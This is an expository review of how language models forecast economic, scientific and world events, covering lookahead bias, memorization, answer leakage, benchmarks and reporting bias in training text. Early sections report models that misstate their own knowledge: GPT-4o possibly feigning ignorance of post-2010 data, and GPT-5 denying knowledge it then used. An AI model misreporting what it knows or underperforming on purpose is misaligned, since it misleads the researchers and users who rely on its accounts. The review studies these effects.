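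Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it to predict quarterly GDP growth. When this instruction appeared only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, the model correctly judged whether growth was above 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its real cutoff. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. When the question repeated the instruction, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010 and answered correctly for about 69% of the remaining 13.

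That drop doesn't prove that the stronger instruction worked. The model may have imitated a 2010 forecaster by refusing to answer or making mistakes while the figures remained stored in its parameters.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,226 US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. When measuring knowledge, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 scored 76%, compared with about 27% for random guessing.

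In another version of the questions, each answer option stated whether the model already knew the outcome or was predicting it. GPT-5 chose an "already know" answer 39% of the time. Telling it to answer as of the end of the previous month reduced this to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%.

Discarding the facts that a model reports knowing doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 answered that it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. It got 75% right on facts from before its measured knowledge boundary that it reported not knowing, compared with 33% for later facts. Some of these answers may have come from inference. If GPT-5 remembered roughly where Intel's shares traded that winter, it could pick the closest option without having stored the exact price. A backtest would count the answer as a successful forecast whether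 GPT-5 recalled the exact price or inferred it.

Removing names, dates and numbers from the text is another common safeguard. Lopez-Lira's team removed these details from earnings calls, but GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and 31% of the time for the smallest third of companies. The removed details might also have helped a model make a legitimate forecast, so a drop in accuracy after editing doesn't prove that the earlier accuracy came from memory.

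### Tests for memory inside a forecast

Lopez-Lira's team proves that a model's answers about a period covered by its training text can't show what it would have predicted without that text. The model could have recalled a correct answer instead of working it out, and a wrong answer could be either a real forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, that it was May 2005 and gave it the latest US growth rate, inflation rate and interest rate (3%). They also told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. The model reasoned that the central bank would raise the interest rate by a quarter of a point at each of its eight meetings, and correctly predicted 5% for May 2006. The reasoning is sensible, but a model that remembered the answer could have written the same explanation.

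Their first test repeats the forecast request with the same statistics and 2002 cutoff, but changes the date to one well after the model's release. If the model follows the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match. The second test moves the cutoff up to the date of the original forecast. It checks for a different bias, in which a model forecasts well because it knows a great deal about the economic conditions of the period, which it will not know for future periods.

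Every model that Eliseev and Seleznev tested failed both tests. This is good evidence that the models' forecasts depended on the date in ways the researchers didn't want, but it doesn't establish that the models were remembering outcomes. A person who stopped reading the news in 2002 might reasonably make different forecasts for 2006 and 2041, because old knowledge becomes less relevant.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measure recall separately and check whether it improves the forecasts. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company name, a ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third possible answer. They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability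 of about 99.99%, though the prompt contained no news.

They also had the model rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. They then fitted the next day's return, in percentage points, with a formula that includes

0.141 × rating + 0.162 × rating × recall

The rating is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. A step from neutral to good corresponds to a return 0.14 points higher when the recall measure is 0, and 0.30 points higher when it is 1. The second coefficient was 3.64 times its standard error, well above the usual threshold of about 2.

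On 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, the effect of recall was no longer significant. But the recall measure was below 0.0001 throughout that year, so the regression had almost no variation in recall. The measure's sharp drop after the cutoff is better evidence that it reflects training text.

The result from before the cutoff has another possible explanation. Models remember heavily reported events best, and headlines about major events may predict the next day's return better, even for a reader who doesn't remember that return. Gao's team strengthen their case by showing that the direction the model recalled predicted returns without any headline. This proves that the model remembered some outcomes, but it is weaker evidence that those memories affected how it rated headlines.

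The measure used by Gao's team also relies on the model answering "unknown" when it doesn't remember. Qian and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it continued to claim knowledge until early 2023. Some of the recall that Gao's team measured for that period may therefore have been false.

The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, after the cutoff, so memory can't be the only explanation. Without the recall terms in the formula, a step from neutral to good corresponded to a return 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.21 before the cutoff.

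Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data, has been less successful. Roy and colleagues tried to identify which of seven models had trained on text from a given date. They scored each method by how often it ranked a model that had trained on such text above one that had not, so guessing would score 0.5. Raw scores reached 0.99, mostly because of differences in scale between the models. After the researchers removed those differences, scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.54. Morris and colleagues had predicted this result for typical documents, because most modern models train on too much text for each document to leave a clear trace.

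Testing on events after the cutoff avoids recall. However, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that market conditions change too, so worse performance after the cutoff doesn't by itself prove that the model had been remembering earlier outcomes. The review also warns that failing to elicit a memory doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

### False recall

A model's average log loss is lowest when the probability it gives a remembered score matches how often such memories are right. Suppose a model recalls 2–1 for the Rovers match, gives that score a probability of 90%, and divides the other 10% among the remaining scores in their usual proportions. If the memory is right, the model's loss is 3.3 bits lower than the Poisson predictor's. If it is wrong, the loss is 3.2 bits higher. Relying on memories this heavily therefore raises the average loss if fewer than about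 49% of them are right. A model with no memory of the match falls back on the Poisson predictor and has the same loss.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for a similar effect across different events. They tested four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The models had to recall the outcomes of 1,300 questions from 2023 and 2024 and forecast 1,350 questions dated September 2026 or later. For each forecast, the researchers found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model remembered their outcomes.

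Forecasts were worse when the model had misremembered similar past events. Squared error was 0.20 higher when the model recalled the wrong outcome for all ten questions than when its recall was partly correct, and 0.07 higher when it had no memory of any of them. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25.

The study can't establish the researchers' conclusion that reducing false memories matters more than adding knowledge. Some subjects may be hard both to remember and to forecast, without one causing the other. Most of the forecast questions had no known outcome yet, and the paper is unclear in places about whether it scored forecasts against outcomes or market prices, so some of the measured error may be disagreement with bettors. The "confidently wrong" label is also misleading, because the models gave less extreme probabilities when they misremembered an outcome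 than when they remembered it correctly.

### Whether recall and modeling compete

One could object that recall and modeling aren't alternatives, because a process model has to be built from past cases. A statistician estimating how many goals Rovers will score starts with a list of their results, and a language model that has memorized thousands of matches seems well placed to do the same.

Remembering individual cases isn't always necessary. To calculate a team's average goals per match, one needs only the total number of goals and the number of matches, so one can forget each score after adding it. Training works similarly, in that each document changes the parameters a little and the program then moves on to the next.

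Remembering an outcome can even stop a model from learning more from the case. The effect of an outcome on the model's parameters during training depends on how far its predicted probability was from 1. When the model first sees the 2–1 result and gives it a probability of 9.2%, the gradient on that result's logit has size 0.91. Once the model remembers the result and gives it 99%, the size is only 0.01. The model then learns almost nothing about football from the remaining copies, even if its model of the process is still poor. Storage is also limited, which may be why memorization fell in the experiments by Morris and colleagues once the text exceeded the model's capacity.

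The objection is stronger when a model is making a forecast. A model that remembers similar past events can use them as examples, including in ways its training never prepared it for. Bhaskara and colleagues found that models forecast better on questions where they more accurately remembered the most similar past events. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted dissimilar past events, so it doesn't just reflect a generally better memory, though it could still reflect better coverage of some subjects in the training text.

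How much recall and modeling compete during training therefore depends on the mix of documents. Removing duplicate reports shifts the reward toward modeling, because recall then saves fewer bits per score, while a process model still saves 0.1 bits on each distinct score. Deduplication doesn't remove sibling documents, such as a league table and a match report, because they have almost no text in common.

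## Predicting outcomes that no training document contained

A language model can't recall a football score that no training document reported or hinted at, so new outcomes are the cleanest test of whether it has learned how the world behaves. Researchers test models on events from after the training cutoff and on unpublished experiments, or train models only on old text so that later events are new to them. In these tests, language models have predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists and matched the economists' consensus on economic figures. But a model can also do well because the question hints at the answer, and good results alone don't show whether it learned the skill from records of events.

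### How the answer can leak into the question

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, so a single page published after the event can let them look up the outcome instead of predicting it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had models with web search estimate US economic figures every hour until the official release. When they let the models continue for five days after a release, the estimates jumped to the published value.

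The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Nako and Jatowt (2025), in *Navigating Tomorrow*, asked models whether events would happen, half of them real and half invented by a language model. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions of the real events from summaries of news articles, so they could include details that nobody knew beforehand. The dates may have been an even stronger clue, because the researchers requested invented events from early 2023, while most of the real ones came from after June 2023. If the questions kept those dates, a model could have scored well just by answering "yes" to the later ones.

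Published odds contain other people's forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that the best models of 2024 had a Brier score of about 0.136 on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions, and about 0.122 when they also received the crowd's forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Using the odds is sensible for anyone who needs a good forecast, but the improvement is weak evidence of the model's own forecasting ability.

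A high score can mean little even without a leak. In a study from September 2026, 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 made-up social media posts. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that the models were right 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. The best models showed some skill in a simpler test of likes against dislikes, with a Matthews correlation of 0.29 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction). *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) calls this weak prediction of individuals.

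### Neuroscience and social science experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known early test of this kind. Neuroscientists took abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the results but not the background or methods, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". They made 200 pairs of real and altered abstracts, and the task was to pick the real one.

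The models picked whichever abstract had the lower perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per token, so the test measures almost exactly what pretraining optimizes. The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Counting only answers from the people with the most expertise on each question raised the human score to 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues ran several checks. Models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have been using the background and methods too. They did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although early papers were more likely to have had a draft online before the models' cutoffs. A standard measure of memorization also showed no sign of the test abstracts, but this is weak evidence because the measure gave similar values for articles known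 to be in the training text and articles known to be absent from it. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or the test abstracts, and it also beat the experts.

Picking the real abstract is still easier than predicting an experiment from its plan, because scientists write abstracts after they know the results and choose which background to mention accordingly. The experts read the same abstracts, but models might be better at detecting such clues, or slightly unnatural wording in an altered sentence.

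In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials that participants saw and had it simulate the answers of many different Americans. They predicted each effect by comparing the average simulated answers between experimental conditions. Across 476 effects from 70 survey experiments, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasts. Accuracy remained high for studies that were still unpublished, which the researchers examined separately to check whether the model was recalling published results.

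Doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, so a correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the version that appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Human forecasters also overestimated them. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments.

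*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. Many of those papers may have been in the model's training data, so this figure is harder to interpret than the one for unpublished studies. Predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

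### Results of AI research

AI research produces so many new results that researchers can easily test models on recent ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two methods from the same paper to language models and asked them which had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than the June 2024 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

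Without further training, GPT-4.1 was right about 51% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes the chance score hard to define. They asked about each pair of methods twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that always chose the first method would score 0, so a score near 50% may reflect some knowledge.

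The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of relevant papers from before June 2024. Its accuracy rose to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so the expert comparison is much less certain than the result on the full set.

New papers usually report that their own method won, so a model could have learned to favor the newer method. This is unlikely, because the researchers found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished research projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 77% for published work. Hindsight may explain part of the drop, because the descriptions of published methods came from papers whose authors already knew the results,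 but the unpublished set is too small to be sure.

More recent models can predict experiments without special training. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), had three models propose and run changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted the new score from the old score, the idea and the code. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, the researchers had 269 results:

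| Model | R² | Direction correct | Change in prediction per unit of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

If the changes in score followed a bell curve, an R² of 0.49 would save about 0.49 bits per experiment once the predictions were rescaled. The neural network that best predicted share returns saved only 0.006 bits per month.

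Bansal and colleagues conclude from the last column that all the models underestimated large changes. But even an ideal forecaster would appear to do this when outcomes are only partly predictable. If every prediction equaled the average outcome given the forecaster's information, the number in the last column would equal R². It is higher for all five models. Dividing R² by the last column gives the average actual change per point of predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 point, the actual improvement should have averaged about 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 points, and for Kimi K3 about 0.62. By this measure, the models predicted changes that were too large.

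The experimental runs were new, but the tasks came from old public competitions on the website Kaggle. The models had probably read discussions of what worked on the same data, so some of their apparent skill may be recall. Half of the ideas were meant to make the score worse, which may have made the direction of the change easier to guess than in ordinary research.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests predictions of 1,173 experiments by AI agents and measures errors relative to the typical change in score between consecutive experiments in a run. A simple baseline, which guesses that each experiment's score will equal the best so far, has an average error of 0.56. A model shows some understanding of the experiments only if its error is lower.

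### Forecasting tournaments

World events are harder to test because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. To set a human standard for ForecastBench, its creators, Ezra Karger and colleagues, gave people random selections of 20 questions from a set of 200 and combined their answers. They did this separately for the general public and for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The scores for 2024 in *Foresight Arena* were:

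| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent to always being |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 0.25 | 50% sure |
| Best models, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 | 84% sure |
| Best models, with the crowd's forecast | 0.122 | 86% sure |
| General public | 0.121 | 86% sure |
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 89% sure |

The last column describes a hypothetical forecaster who is equally confident in every answer and whose confidence matches how often they are right. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

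*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported a system whose scores on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. This is a large improvement on the 2024 models, though it doesn't prove that the system was as good as the superforecasters. On MarketLiquid, a harder set of questions, the system did worse than the market consensus. Neither result covers the frontier models of 2026.

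Metaculus, a forecasting website, also runs contests for AI systems. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how these contests combine the best AI systems and compare them with about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions. With so few questions, luck can have a large effect on the result. If the gap in squared error between two forecasters varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, an average gap of less than about 0.03 over 100 questions could easily be luck. For comparison, the gap between superforecasters and the best models in 2024 was only 0.04.

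### Live estimates of economic figures

Governments publish most economic figures weeks after the period they describe. Economists estimate them in the meantime, a practice called nowcasting. Zhao and colleagues tested four language models on 16 US figures released between December 2025 and May 2026, including output, inflation and unemployment. The models could search the web and gave an estimate every hour before the official figure existed.

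The main comparison was with Bloomberg's consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. The researchers weighted errors by how much each figure moves the stock market. A surprise is the difference between a figure and the consensus, and they used past data to calculate how share prices usually respond to it. For each release, they turned the model's predicted surprise into a predicted market movement and compared it with the actual one. If E is the total squared error of these predictions, then

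score = (E of consensus − E of model) / (E of consensus + E of model)

The consensus predicts no surprise, so its score is 0. GPT-5 effectively tied with it, scoring +0.004, which means its squared error was 0.8% smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B did somewhat worse than the consensus but better than ARIMA, a statistical method that extrapolates from past figures. The smaller Qwen3-80B did about as well as ARIMA.

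The researchers also simulated hourly bets on three of the figures. For output, bets based on three of the four models made more money than bets based on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's estimate, though bets based on the New York Fed's estimate made more than any of them. For unemployment, the best model beat the Chicago Fed's estimate. For consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every model.

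A model could match the consensus by finding economists' forecasts online, without having its own account of the economy. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it. They also show that on 8 April, GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation for March 2026 jumped from about 2.7% to 3%, close to the eventual figure. That day, a government report showed falling gasoline stocks and production, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned about inflation. An economist might have raised the estimate in response to this news, but GPT-5 could have raised its estimate because it read an economist's article.

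In July and August 2026, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, both alone and as a team of three copies in which one coordinated, one researched and one checked. The single model scored −0.080 and the team scored +0.020. The actual surprises averaged 0.62 on the researchers' scale. The single model predicted surprises averaging 0.97 and got the direction right 38% of the time. The team predicted surprises averaging 0.26 and got the direction right 54% of the time.

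Caution helps when a forecaster is often wrong about the direction of a surprise. If all surprises were the same size and a forecaster got the direction right with probability p, the best prediction would be 2p − 1 times that size, or 8% of it when p is 54%. The team's predictions were still much larger than that, so its positive score suggests that it either did better on the surprises that mattered most to the market or was lucky.

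### A model that knows nothing after 1930

A model trained only on old text can be tested at once on decades of later events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They then measured its log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day".

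Talkie's loss per byte of text rises for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This could mean that talkie predicts the near future better than the distant future. The loss would then level off because predictions can't get much worse once knowing the situation in 1930 no longer helps.

New words could produce much of the same curve. Suppose a 100-byte description contains "Sputnik", the name of the first artificial satellite, launched in 1957. If a predictor treated those seven letters as random, the name would add 33 bits of loss, or 0.33 bits per byte. If the predictor gave the event itself a 10% chance, the event would add only 3.3 bits, or 0.03 bits per byte. A real name would add less than random letters because it follows spelling patterns, but unfamiliar names could still affect the result far more than unexpected events.

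Familiar words also change their meaning. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes a model trained on dated American texts from 1990 to 2019. In the 1990s, the words that could replace "cell" in a sentence mostly concerned biology or confinement, and by the 2000s many concerned phones. The paper's method can correct for some of the mixing of old and new usage. The model's raw probabilities filled the blank in "President ___ made a speech today" with Obama for every year, but after the correction its answers matched the presidents' actual terms. The talkie curve has no comparable correction.

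Loss also rises because Talkie can't recall later events from its training text. That text covers many of the events before 1931, so memorization partly explains the low loss on them. The choice of events may also matter, since editors picked them and the subjects vary by decade.

Some later text also leaked into the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a 1925 book might have a preface from a 1960 edition, or a library might list the wrong date. Levine and colleagues admit that their filter missed some of it. Talkie learned about parts of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This would lower its loss on events of the 1930s and 1940s, and may partly explain why the largest rise comes later.

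A fairer test would keep the words the same and change only the outcome, as BrainBench does. Researchers could compare talkie's loss on "Truman defeated Dewey in the presidential election" and "Dewey defeated Truman in the presidential election". Each name is equally unfamiliar in both sentences, so the difference in loss would depend mostly on which outcome the model predicted.

Talkie's opinions are poor evidence about its ability to forecast. When asked about a second world war, its chat version replied that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Many people in 1930 hoped that was true, and a model trained to predict their writing should reproduce that hope. Levine and colleagues also want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. This would test reasoning more than the ability to predict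 events.

### Training on known outcomes

Developers can also train a model directly to forecast, using questions that have since been resolved. If the penalty is the Brier score, the target is the same as in pretraining, because the average penalty is lowest when the forecast probability matches how often such events happen. But outcomes are a tiny share of the tokens in pretraining, while here every penalty is for a forecast. The model also learns about recent events from the training questions, so the test questions have to come from after the last training question.

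Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million answers from participants in 210 experiments. These answers are close to pure records. For studies the model had never seen, its predicted distributions of answers matched the real ones 26% better than before fine-tuning and 13% better than GPT-4o's. A model can therefore learn something from records that carries over to new experiments. The result shows less about pretraining, where such records are rare and mixed with other text.

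In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 must already have had much of the knowledge before fine-tuning. Each of the 6,000 training answers indicated only which of two AI research methods had won, at most one bit of information, yet the model's accuracy rose from 51% to 77%. The same training improved GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-4.1 had probably learned relevant facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it to use them and perhaps also to answer consistently when the order of the methods changed.

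The BrainBench results also suggest that models gain this predictive ability in pretraining. Models without chat training outscored their chat versions, and training one model on 1.3 billion more tokens of neuroscience text raised its score by only 3%. But this doesn't show that the models learned mainly from records, because scientific papers contain both results and the authors' explanations of them.

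It is also unclear how much the models rely on human reasoning. On BrainBench, the correlation between which questions models and people found hard was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between different models. Models trained on reversed text also do well on the test, which *Beyond Human-Like Processing* takes as evidence that language models learn patterns of any kind, even ones that don't resemble human language. Both findings suggest that the models were not simply following the steps an expert would take.

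Other evidence favors reasoning. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, more reasoning before answering raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, though it made little difference for the two weakest models. But Wen and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at 48%, compared with 77% after training on the outcomes alone. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, since the model's accuracy was close to chance when it produced that reasoning. Reasoning written by better models may be worth training on.

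Records can also help a model that receives them after training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new changes in the same research setting. Adding this knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching models or increasing reasoning.

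Luo and colleagues suggest training versions of their neuroscience model on different sets of papers to see which kinds help it predict. This approach could also separate records from human reasoning more easily than it could with news stories, because scientific papers usually put results and discussion in different sections.

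## Which observations get written down

Published papers are a biased sample of experiments because researchers are more likely to publish some results than others. A model that predicts published results well may therefore be less accurate for experiments in general. Newspapers, diaries and photo captions raise the same problem, since people write down only a small part of what they observe and don't choose it at random.

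### The selection function

The selection function s(e) is the probability that someone writes down an event of kind e when it happens. If P(e) is the share of all events that are of kind e, then P(e)s(e) is the probability that an event is of that kind and also ends up in text. Dividing by the total for all kinds gives the share among reported events:

P(e | reported) = P(e)s(e) / Σ P(e′)s(e′)

To reach the lowest log loss on text, a predictor has to give each event its probability among reported events rather than P(e), its probability among all events. The two are equal only if people report every kind of event at the same rate.

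Suppose scientists test 10,000 hypotheses, 10% of which are true. A study comes out positive 80% of the time if its hypothesis is true (its power) and 5% of the time if the hypothesis is false (its false-positive rate). Journals publish 90% of positive results and 20% of negative ones.

| | Studies carried out | Studies published |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, hypothesis true | 800 | 720 |
| Positive, hypothesis false | 450 | 405 |
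| Negative | 8,750 | 1,750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,875 |
| Share positive | 12.5% | 39% |

A model that predicts a positive result 39% of the time matches the rate in published studies but overestimates the rate in the laboratory, which is 12.5%. Training on journals pushes the model toward 39%, because predicting 12.5% would add 0.33 bits of loss per published result. For a scientist planning a new study, 39% is the worse prediction by 0.25 bits.

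Selective publication leaves some statistics unchanged. In this example, 64% of positive results come from true hypotheses, both among all studies (800 of 1,250) and among published ones (720 of 1,125), because journals publish positive results at the same rate whether or not the hypothesis is true. But selection raises the share of results that are positive. A model could therefore learn from the literature how likely a hypothesis with a positive result is to be true and still greatly overestimate how often studies produce positive results.

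### When text cannot separate the two factors

The odds of a positive result in the journals are 1,125 to 1,750, or 0.64. This is the odds in the laboratory (0.14) multiplied by the ratio of the two publication rates (4.5). The literature would have the same mix if 39% of all studies came out positive and journals published every result at the same rate, or if only 5% came out positive and journals were 12 times as likely to publish positive results.

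This is true in general. Take any other distribution P′ that gives some probability to every kind of event that people report, and let

s′(e) = c × P(e)s(e) / P′(e)

where the constant c is small enough to keep s′ at or below 1. P′ and s′ together produce exactly the same mix of reports as P and s. Statisticians say that P is not identifiable from such reports, meaning that even an unlimited number of them would not determine it. Log loss gives no reason to prefer the true pair.

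A register that records every event of a given kind avoids selection bias among those events. A league's box scores summarize every match, including the dull draws, and a server's automatic log includes routine requests. A model can learn from box scores how often each result happens, then compare them with newspaper reports to learn which matches reporters prefer to write about.

A partial registry narrows the possible explanations. Trial registries list medical trials before anyone knows the results. If a registry listed all 10,000 studies in the example but no results, a reader could work out that 7,125 of them never reached a journal. Anywhere from none to all of those could be positive, so between 11% and 83% of all studies came out positive. This rules out the 5% explanation but not the 39% one. A registry that also required researchers to post their results would settle the question.

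Overlap between reporters also helps in estimating how many events occurred. Suppose a local newspaper reports 60 burglaries and a police newsletter reports 50, with 30 in both. The newsletter covered half of the newspaper's cases. If the two choose their cases independently, the newsletter probably covered half of all burglaries, so there were about 100. In practice, both probably prefer the more dramatic burglaries, which would make this estimate too low.

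A model's training text can also describe the selection function directly. A paper on publication bias might explain that journals reject most negative results, and the model could use this to correct its estimate of 39%. It would then have learned about the laboratory from a scientist's analysis as well as from the records.

### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. People wrote "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

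For crashes, they could compare the text with government statistics on US travel in 2006. Dividing the number of phrases by the number of crashes gives a rough measure of selection:

| | Crashes | Phrases such as "car crash" | Phrases per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Writers can mention the same crash many times, so the average number of mentions takes the place of s(e) in the formula. By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The web text also covers other years, other countries and film plots, so the figure is approximate. But the difference is big enough to reverse the ranking of risks. Per mile traveled, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as airplanes, yet plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle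 crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they don't describe someone as "a man with two legs". People also write about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will mention the houses that burned down but probably not the chipmunks that died. Unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's left arm, usually go unmentioned.

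A learner that takes text at face value can draw strange conclusions. Cyc, a hand-built database of general knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its only entries for people from that time were for famous ones.

Text still conveys ordinary facts indirectly. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep daily. In "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", the "but" makes sense because crashes often hurt people. A model that knows this can predict the "but" better, so log loss can reward learning a fact that the text doesn't state.

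### Early language models and rare events

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether three early language models had picked up such unstated facts. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the verbs with statistics on how often people do each thing in a lifetime. The KL divergence from the real frequencies was 2.94 for word counts from the web, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but overestimated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the counts did.

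The errors partly reflected each model's training data. BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, overestimated how often people die, perhaps because so many Wikipedia articles are about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested. A model with the lowest possible loss would complete "The person is ___" the way writers do, whether or not that matches how people spend their time, so neither result is necessarily a failure of prediction.

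### Green bananas and blue penguins

Questions about typical colors test knowledge of the world more directly. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had people rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because readers assume that a banana is yellow. For objects with one typical color, the color that most often precedes the object's name in those books was correct 43.9% of the time. The best small language model, a version of RoBERTa, was correct 42.9% of the time, even though the researchers used the question wording that worked best for each object.

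Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size and found that larger models did no better. All of their models were small by later standards. They also note that the most common color for "penguin" in Wikipedia is blue, because one article, on a species called the blue penguin, distorts the count.

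Much larger models did better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same single-color objects:

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 34.8% | 53.0% |
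| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 53.0% | 80.8% |

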